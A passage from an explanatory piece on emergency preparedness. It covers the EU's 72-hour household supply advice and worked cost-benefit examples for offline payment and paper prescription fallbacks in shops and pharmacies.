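In March 2025, the European Commission encouraged households to keep enough essential supplies for at least 72 hours. These supplies also help people who have none, by reducing demand on shops. For example, if a town's shops can serve only 30% of normal demand and 70% of households can live on their own supplies for three days, the shops can serve everyone else.

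On the fourth day, the stocked households need food again, and the shops can still serve only 30%. The advice therefore suits an outage of a few days, but not one of several weeks. Sweden advises households to prepare for a week. In either case, people have to buy the supplies beforehand, because a rush after the outage starts would empty the shelves sooner. Governments may also need to help people who cannot afford to stock up.

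### What spare capacity is worth

A fallback saves a company money if it costs less per year than the losses it prevents in an average year. Suppose a shop sells €20,000 of goods a day, 90% of them by card, with a margin of 25%. A day without cards costs it €4,500 if none of those sales are made later. If that happens once in five years, the average loss is €900 a year. An offline payment system that prevents 80% of that loss saves €720 a year, so it is worth buying at €500 a year.

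If customers make 70% of the missed purchases later, the saving falls to €216 and the shop would do better without the system. Customers might still be better off with it, particularly if they would otherwise go home without food or medicine. Governments therefore have a good reason to require or pay for fallbacks in shops that sell essentials, even when the owners would not choose them.

Restoring software faster can be a better use of money than adding offline capacity. In the pharmacy example, filling 40 prescriptions a day on paper protects every patient for a week. Filling 60 a day protects them for only one more day, and protecting them for two weeks would take 120 a day. A pharmacy that can restore its software within a week therefore needs capacity for only 40. For one that cannot, speeding up recovery may cost less than paying staff to fill another 80 prescriptions a day by hand.
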